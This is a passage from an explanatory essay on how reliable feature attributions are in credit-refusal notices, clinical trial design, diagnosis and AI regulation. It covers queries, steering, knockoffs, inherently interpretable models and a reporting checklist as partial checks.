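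The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders whose AI credit models sometimes had more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not checked whether their method for selecting the reasons they gave applicants produced accurate results, and told them to test it. The lenders updated their policies and reported on their validation work. The CFPB did not publish how many applicants, if any, had received wrong reasons.

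### The Wells Fargo procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, presents a method for finding the reasons behind a credit refusal. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on it. The method compares the rejected applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, measures the gap between their log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds), and divides that gap among the features.

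The division uses Baseline Shapley, which works like SHAP but has a single reference input in place of an average over data. With two features, where $D$ marks the applicant's values and $A$ the reference's, the contribution of the first feature is

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]\Big\}.$$

Each bracket is the effect of switching the first feature from the reference's value to the applicant's. The second feature has the applicant's value in one bracket and the reference's in the other. The method needs $2^K$ model runs for $K$ features, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 features.

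Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. For one refused applicant, with a probability of 86%, the largest contributors to the gap were accounts 30 days late (31%), the amount past due (29%), credit age (27%) and accounts 60 days late (17%). A notice giving the top two reasons would have listed late payments twice and left out credit age. Nair and colleagues recommend treating correlated features as one. When they did so, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30%, with a negative share for balance offsetting the excess over 100%. How a lender groups features can therefore change which reasons an applicant sees.

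Shanklin and colleagues examined which of this procedure's choices the rules support, beginning with the reference. In the demonstration, Nair and colleagues set every feature of the reference to its 75th percentile, which gave it a default probability of 1.6%, far inside the approved region. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the CFPB's example methods uses such a comparison, and applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of the standard than how they differ from an excellent borrower. Nair and colleagues' method permits this choice but does not require it. The rules do not require it either, since the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

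Shanklin and colleagues found no clear answer to how a lender should treat features that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect evenly, giving each feature 2, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

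Suppose this applicant's score is 3.5 above the approval line. Fixing either listed problem alone would not be enough, while fixing the high use of credit alone would remove the full 4 and lead to approval. If the high use of credit were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking features by the effect of replacing each one alone is also flawed, because it assigns no importance to two problems that are each enough to trigger the same penalty.

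The rules do not resolve this conflict, because a lender has to disclose the principal reasons but not how much each one counted. The law requires the reasons to be accurate, complete and drawn from the model, but the lender can largely choose the reference, how to group features and how to treat joint effects. Each of these choices can change the reasons.

### Two sets of borrowers, two sets of reasons

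A lender that compares refused applicants with people near the approval line must still choose which people to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto, who had also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They simulated credit records in five rounds, so that they knew every applicant's true risk, and trained a model that refused the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants per round, they computed Baseline Shapley contributions against 50 people the model had only just approved. They did this once with 50 chosen at random and once with the 50 whom the model's decision trees treated most like the applicant.

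The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. By comparison, swapping the trained model for the true risk formula, with the same 50 people, changed it for about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered much more than the model's errors. In the case with the largest swing between late payments and revolving credit (such as credit cards), the applicant had one account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000:

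| | Random near-passing borrowers | Similar near-passing borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with any late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of credit age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Both groups consist of people who barely passed, and their total distances from the applicant are almost equal. Late payments lead by a wide margin when the applicant is compared with the random group, and revolving credit does when the comparison is with the similar group. The similar borrowers all had a late account too, so late payments did less to distinguish them from the applicant. Both lists are arithmetically correct, and it is not clear which group is the right one to use.

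Credit age shows how an accurate contribution can still mislead. The applicant's oldest account was 24 years old, yet credit age is the second-largest reason when the applicant is compared with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built a risk formula in which a young credit file lowers the risk of people who use much of their limit. A lender may write just "length of credit history", which the applicant would almost certainly take to mean that their history is too short. Real credit models may not contain such an interaction, and the applicant was selected as an extreme case, but nothing in the notice would alert a reader to either kind of problem.

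Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reasons for a score from the evidence about the person. Their alternative measure compares the predicted odds of default before and after the lender learns one block of information. Among refused applicants, revolving credit contributed 0.42 on average to the score gap but added only 0.19 once the rest of the record was known, because late payments and inquiries already reflect much of the same financial stress. A manager who read the 0.42 as the evidence of risk that revolving credit adds would overestimate it by a factor of about two.

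### Trial criteria with a value near zero

Medical researchers use attributions to make decisions about patients, who never see the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues list uses in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and prognosis, and clinical trial design. Their trial example is *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, a 2021 *Nature* paper by Liu and colleagues. Cancer trials exclude many patients, for instance because of a laboratory value, and Liu and colleagues wanted to know which exclusions matter. They simulated lung-cancer trials on health records under different sets of eligibility criteria and used Shapley values to divide the change in the hazard ratio among the criteria. The hazard ratio is the rate of death among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a lower number favors the treatment.

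Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mark criteria that "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". A trial designer who accepts this will drop those criteria and expect the same result. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the criteria could be added, and effects in opposite directions cancel. Two invented criteria are enough to show it:

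| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.85 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.75 |

Adding A first raises the ratio by 0.05, and adding it after B lowers the ratio by 0.05, so A's Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. But dropping A when both criteria are in place raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.80, which makes the treatment look less effective. The impossibility theorem covers features with a range of values, and an eligibility criterion is either on or off, but averaging is enough here to produce the false conclusion that dropping A makes no difference.

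If a trial designer drops an eligibility criterion that matters, the trial may enroll patients whom the drug helps less and understate its benefit to the others. If a large Shapley value leads the designer to keep a criterion that does nothing, the trial turns away patients for no reason. The finished trial would not expose either mistake, because nobody runs the same trial again with the other criteria.

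Unlike most users of attributions, Liu and colleagues could check their result by rerunning the simulated trials with the looser criteria. They reported that the pool of eligible patients more than doubled on average while the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. This is good evidence about dropping the whole set of criteria, at least within the health records they used. It does not establish whether any single criterion in the set had no effect, which the Shapley values were meant to show.

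### Clinicians and a biased model

Hospitals may hope that an explanation will let a doctor notice when a diagnostic model is relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study in *JAMA*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

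| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians doing worse than with no AI. They were judging written cases, so the figures may not apply to the treatment of real patients.

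A hospital can learn from later tests that a diagnosis was wrong, but not what the heat maps contributed to the mistake. Later work, including the review of heat-map studies and the experiment with fraud analysts described earlier, has not shown that explanations reliably protect people from a faulty model.

### What the EU asks providers to file

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which include systems that score people's creditworthiness. Its documentation duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and inspectors rely on the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, quotes the requirements from the text as amended in 2026:

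| Provision | What it requires | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Documentation of "the general logic of the AI system" | Inspectors and conformity assessors |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the outputs | Inspectors and the people who oversee the system |
| Article 86(1) | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision | People subject to certain automated decisions |

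The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but a provider has to check the amended text for the date that now applies to its system.

None of these provisions requires any particular technique, including feature attribution. The wording of Article 86 also differs from the American rule, which requires accurate reasons. An explanation that misdescribes the decision could hardly count as meaningful, but a person reading it can judge only whether it is clear. A provider could therefore satisfy the reader with a plausible but wrong explanation, and an inspector without access to the model would also struggle to detect the error.

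### Would two analysts file the same account?

Mahale asked whether circuits are stable enough as technical evidence for such a filing. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and the connections between them that researchers hold responsible for a behavior. To find one, an analyst scores each connection by how much it seems to affect the output and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The methods Mahale used estimate these effects from gradients, so they are closely related to feature attribution, but they score a network's internal connections.

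The network was GPT-2 small, an early language model with 156 components and 32,491 connections, as Mahale counts them. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". Researchers have studied this model on this task so often that the combination is a standard test case.

An analyst has to make seven choices, including how to score the connections, what to replace a switched-off component with, how to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behavior, and how high that measure has to be. Mahale took every option from published software and combined them into 18,480 specifications, each of which a competent analyst could defend. One of the scoring options crashed on the standard task, which left 15,840 specifications that ran. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score, and the other 7,561 each produced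 a circuit.

A fixed program then turned every circuit into a short statement of the kind that a provider might file. It recorded whether most of the activity was in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. With $N$ specifications, of which $n_c$ gave statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

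Mahale found that 73.2% of pairs of specifications disagreed. With nine possible statements, the maximum was about 88.9%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. A provider could have chosen either and defended every step. Mahale proposes that evidence is fit to file only if the most common statement comes from a large enough share of the specifications. Even the most lenient threshold is 80%, far above 41.1%.

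Forcing analysts to agree on one choice helps less than a regulator might hope:

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model, the task and the software | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| What replaces a component that is switched off | 70.1% |
| The measure of how well a circuit reproduces the behavior | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

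In the last row, which is the strictest control, the circuits are equally large and the statement gives only the layers, yet more than a quarter of pairs place the behavior in different parts of the network. Simplifying the statement for the public doesn't remove the problem either. Mahale's simplest explanation for an affected person had only two versions, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed, where the maximum possible with two versions is about 50%.

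The disagreement between circuits would be less serious if they did the same job, so Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. The overlap was almost exactly what chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the circuits were not interchangeable. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections.

The results also include evidence for circuits. Among circuits of equal size, pairs disagreed on the full statement 27.5% of the time, against 42.3% for randomly chosen connections, so the method does find something about the network. The headline figure also depends on which specifications survived. Over half of the survivors used the same measure of circuit quality, because the other three measures ruled out most of their circuits. A different mix would have given a different percentage, although Mahale reports high rates of disagreement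 in nearly every variation tried.

The study measures consistency, not correctness, since analysts who agree can share a mistake. But disagreement limits how often they can be right, because if exactly one of the nine statements describes the network, at most 41.1% of the specifications led to it. The study covers one small model from 2019 and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a repeat on a second model. A lender's SHAP values may be more or less stable, but the lender could measure their stability the same way.

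### Why few harms are on record

Published accounts of people who lost a loan, a place in a trial or the right treatment because of a wrong attribution are rare. Documenting such a harm means showing that the attribution was wrong about the model, which takes the missing ground truth, or at least access to the model and a reason to suspect a problem. The people harmed generally have neither. An applicant who pays off the wrong debt and is refused again will probably blame the lender's standards or their own finances, and has no cause to suspect the reasons the lender gave.

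Institutions that do have access may never check. The auto lenders in the CFPB's examinations could have tested their reasons at any time, but they started only after examiners told them to. The examinations established that the lenders had not done this check, which doesn't show that any reasons were wrong, and nobody could count the wrong ones until someone had tested them.

Some failures may also do little damage. US lenders give refused applicants a short list of factors without numbers, so an attribution can be wrong in its details and still produce the right list. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 68% of refused applicants kept the same leading reason when the comparison group changed. Liu and colleagues reran their trials before recommending looser criteria. A careful user may catch a bad attribution before it reaches anyone, which would leave no public record either.

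The absence of exposed cases is weak evidence that lenders' listed reasons for refusing credit are usually right. Suppose that lenders send 100,000 refusals, that the listed reasons are wrong in either 1% or 20% of them, and that each wrong notice has a one-in-a-million chance of being exposed. The probability that no case is exposed is then 99.9% at the lower error rate and 98.0% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after hearing of no cases, put the probability of the lower rate at 50.5%.

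## What can be checked without knowing the correct attribution?

A lender can learn very little from the rarity of exposed cases, but it can run its own model at any time. It can check whether a slightly higher income would change a score, even if nobody knows the correct attribution for income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the end-task, then querying the model until its outputs settle the question. Where direct queries would take too much computation or cover too little, there are other partial checks, which differ in who can run them.

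### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many queries are enough to detect that a model responds to a feature it should ignore. The auditor keeps every other feature fixed, draws $n$ random values of this one from a range just above its current value, and runs the model on each. If any output is higher than the original, the auditor concludes that the model responds to the feature. A model that ignores the feature returns the same output every time, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is

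$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

where $\delta$ is the width of the range, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest rise the auditor wants to catch, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change.

If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, it takes a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ on either side to return to its original level. The change can therefore be detected over a stretch of width at least $2\varepsilon/L$, and a random query lands there with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$.

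Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the output changes no faster than the feature ($L = 1$). The auditor tests a range of 0.05 and wants to detect a rise of 0.01. A query reveals the rise if it lands in a stretch 0.02 wide, so each query has a 40% chance of detecting it. The probability that ten queries all miss is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so the sensitivity is more than 99%.

The formula assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the output peaks only at the far end of the range, half of the stretch lies outside it, and each query's chance of detecting the response drops to 20%. Ten queries then detect the response 89% of the time, and the auditor needs 21 to reach 99%. The test detects only rises, but the auditor can search the same outputs for falls.

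The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features may change together. In the general version of the theorem, one query succeeds with probability $(2\varepsilon/L\delta)^p$ for $p$ features, because every feature's value has to land in its own revealing stretch in the same query. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, that probability is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

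| Features that move together | Queries for 90% sensitivity, peak well inside the range | Queries for 90% sensitivity, peak in a corner of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million |
| 20 | about 210 million | about 220 trillion |

A better search strategy can't remove the exponential growth. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of queries. For these ten features, perfect specificity and 90% sensitivity require at least 922 queries, even if the auditor chooses each query after seeing earlier results and receives the gradient as well as the output.

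The question takes many queries to answer because it covers every combination of pixel values, and a model could respond to one rare combination of ten values and nothing else. Narrower questions take far fewer. Replacing the watermark with plain background takes one query per X-ray. A lender can test ten fields one at a time with 100 queries, although this would miss a response that occurs only when two fields change together. Testing all 45 pairs at 99% sensitivity takes about 1,200 queries.

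The auditor also has to know $L$. If $L$ is 10 rather than 1, the single-feature question takes 113 queries for 99% sensitivity, so an auditor who underestimates $L$ will trust a clean result too much. Boosted trees, which are common in lending, have no finite $L$ because their output jumps at each split. But for a single feature, the developer can read the split points from the trees and run the model once between each neighbouring pair to answer the question exactly.

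Queries can also show how often an attribution method is right on the deployed model itself. Bilodeau and colleagues checked five methods against queried answers on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME clearly beat chance on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better than chance on images.

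A lender could repeat this on its own model. With 14 fields, 500 applicants and 20 altered copies per field for each applicant, it would need 140,000 model runs to measure SHAP's sensitivity and specificity for questions about small changes. Users of attributions normally don't know these rates. But once the lender has run the model on an applicant's altered copies, it can answer the question for that applicant without the attribution.

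These checks require running the model. Outsiders who pool past decisions face the far larger numbers given earlier, and a rejected applicant has no access unless the lender offers a form for trying out changed values. Queries also show only the effects of the changes someone tries. Testing all 14 fields of a loan application is easy, but an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and changing one pixel at a time would rarely reveal that a network relies on a hospital tag.

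### Steering a network's internal features

Some attributions describe a network's internal activity, and an auditor can test them only by intervening inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* runs such a test on attributions to sparse autoencoder features. The researchers gave film reviews to GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in one layer into 32,768 features. They trained a probe to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe's predictions.

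The researchers tested the attributions by steering GPT-2. They raised each of 116 features in turn at the end of a review and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. The table gives the rank correlations between attributions and steering effects, first for the size of the effect and then for its direction. Only the correlations with an asterisk remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

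| Probe | Attribution | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | SHAP and Integrated Gradients (identical here) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weighted sum | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times distance from the baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

A correlation of 0.28 means the SHAP ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by steering effect. On the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. A researcher who took this agreement as confirmation that the attributions were correct would have been badly overconfident.

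The direction column is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. Each SHAP value in the table is averaged over 2,000 reviews, and the baseline is the average of 100 reviews from the same collection. For the weighted-sum probe, the averaged SHAP value equals the probe's weight times the difference between the feature's average in the 2,000 reviews and its average in the 100. Those two averages should be nearly equal, so the sign of the SHAP value depends largely on which 100 reviews the researchers drew. The weights don't depend on the baseline, which probably explains why they predicted direction better.

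The study's results for single reviews avoid the averaging. In each of 100 reviews, the researchers switched features off and compared the effects with that review's SHAP values. Among active features, the correlations averaged 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the weighted-sum probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural probe. These correlations are also low, but another difficulty with the table's results applies to them too.

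The SHAP values explain the probe, while the steering effects were measured on GPT-2's choice of words. If the researchers had measured the weighted-sum probe's output instead, SHAP would have passed perfectly, because resetting a feature to its baseline changes that output by exactly the feature's SHAP value. The low correlations may therefore mean that the probe uses the features differently from GPT-2. That would still matter to researchers who train probes to learn about a language model, because the attributions would mislead them about that model.

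The researchers also edited reviews in ways that should shift the sentiment in a known direction. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the rate fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. An attribution computed on the edited review also describes the text that remains, so it provides little information about the deleted word.

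This check needs access to the network's internals, so it suits the developer or an auditor with the weights. It finds large attributions to features that barely affect the output. It does not show whether researchers named a feature correctly. The result also depends on the chosen output, since a feature could have no effect on "wonderful" and "awful" but change the rest of a reply.

### Limiting false discoveries

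A researcher who tests 32,768 unrelated internal features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 1,600 to seem important by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a decoy to keep the share of false discoveries below a chosen limit. Null networks also estimate what chance can produce, but they do it by randomising the network.

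Enkhbayar recorded the activity of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 most active features and generated a decoy for each. A decoy consists of random numbers with the same correlations to the other features as the original, and the procedure creates it without looking at the labels. He then fitted one classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 columns and scored each feature by how much more weight it got than its decoy:

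$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

A feature with no relation to the labels is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many unrelated features win by at least $t$. The method selects every feature with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \leq -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \geq t} \leq q .$$

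With a limit $q$ of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. To keep the ratio within the limit, at most 11 features can have lost to their decoys by 0.158 or more. The guarantee holds on average over repeated use, so more than 10% of the selections in one run can be false.

The guarantee concerns the relation between features and labels. The labels came from people, and the calculation never used Pythia's output. A selected feature could therefore track sentiment well and have no effect on what Pythia writes. Enkhbayar accepts that association doesn't imply causal importance, but he also describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns, a claim the procedure can't establish.

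He also treats the 383 rejected features as noise. The method limits false selections but not the number of real features it misses, so a rejection is weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to sentiment. The 10% limit is approximate, because the decoys follow a bell curve while many sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero on most inputs.

Knockoffs could test which inputs a model uses if the analyst replaced the labels with the model's own scores. In a lender's records, the analyst would then look for fields that are still related to the score once all the other fields are known. A field that the model ignores has no such relation. An auditor could run this test on stored applications and scores without querying the model, so it can be used in more cases than the direct test.

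The auditor would need every field the model receives, since a missing one could make an ignored field look important. The method also can't separate fields that always vary together, because each adds nothing once the auditor knows the other.

### Training a model to match its attributions

A developer who has not yet trained the model has another option. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company Guide Labs built a language model whose attributions are meant to predict interventions. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, compares the change in output that the attribution predicts, $\hat\Delta$, with the change $\Delta$ that occurs when someone carries out the intervention:

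$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \leq \xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second, validity, requires that the model has met that kind of intervention during training. Otherwise the observed change may only reflect the model's reaction to something unfamiliar, as in many perturbation tests.

Steerling-8B is a model with eight billion parameters that learns by filling in hidden words. The marker for a hidden word appears throughout its training, so it can serve as a baseline. Just before the output layer, a module rewrites the network's internal state as a sum of contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned itself, and a remainder. The output layer only takes weighted sums, so the score of any next word splits exactly into these contributions.

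The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters, and its share shrinks as models grow. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Preparing the data may have taken more resources than the module, because Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion words and word fragments with concepts. About 88% of the total size of the score contributions came through the concept module, but this includes unnamed concepts, so a person could interpret only part of it.

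Agreement is exact if someone changes a concept inside the module, because the arithmetic from there to the output is a sum. It does not follow for interventions earlier in the network. Madsen and colleagues tested this kind of steering on a late version from the main training run. They added a concept's direction to the network's earlier layers and had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

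| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than a prompt did but made the text worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues trace both problems to validity, since the model had not been trained with such an intervention. They then added short phases that trained the model to respond to steering. In a comparison with and without these phases, they raised the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept rating from 1.21 to 1.24, with almost no change on ordinary benchmarks. The model needed training for the specific intervention as well as concepts built into its architecture.

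The attributions to input words have a weaker basis than those to concepts. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the output when the marker replaces it, but they compute it with Integrated Gradients. The two can differ, as in the earlier example $x_1x_2$, where removing either feature lowers the output by 1 but Integrated Gradients gives each only ½. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at points partway between the marker and the word, which do not occur in training.

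The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track measure whether the module detects the right concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of the output passes through the module, and whether each concept points to related words. None of them compares a predicted change with an observed one. The developer could easily make this comparison by replacing words with the marker and checking the attributions against the results.

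This approach can't help a lender that already uses an opaque network. A lender building a new model on 14 fields can get exact agreement more easily by using a weighted sum. The lender may lose some accuracy, but it can measure that loss before deciding.

### Reporting the choices

The remaining check costs almost nothing. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution, so that a reader can reproduce it and judge whether it suits the question. They offer it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Their worked example is a model of credit risk:

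| Item | What the analyst reports | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output | Boosted trees, and one applicant's probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the display changes the numbers | 14 columns |
| 3 | The baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4 | What "absent" means | Values drawn from the baseline without regard to the other fields |
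| 5 | The path or sampling method | An exact SHAP algorithm for trees |
| 6 | The mathematical properties that hold | Completeness, additivity and several others |
| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| 8 | A sanity check | Similarity below 0.1 to the attribution from a randomised model |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise |
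| 10 | Known failures that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

A reader can use the checklist to spot a mismatch between an attribution and its use. Item 3 states what a value of zero is measured against. A reader who knows the impossibility theorem can tell from item 6 that the numbers alone may not show whether a small raise would help.

Item 9 accepts any of several measures, and SHAP's attribution for Model B passes some of them perfectly. A lender could therefore fill in every line honestly and still report a clean result for an attribution that points the applicant in the wrong direction.

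An infidelity of 0.012 means a typical error of about 0.11, because infidelity is an average of squared errors. For a probability of default, that is 11 percentage points, enough to change the decision for many applicants. The example also gives no threshold for an acceptable value, so a reader who sees only the completed list may find 0.012 reassuringly small.

Auditors and other researchers can use this list because they can ask for the model or repeat the calculation. A US refusal notice contains none of the ten items, and most applicants could do little with them. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off one card would change the decision needs the lender to run that query and send the result.
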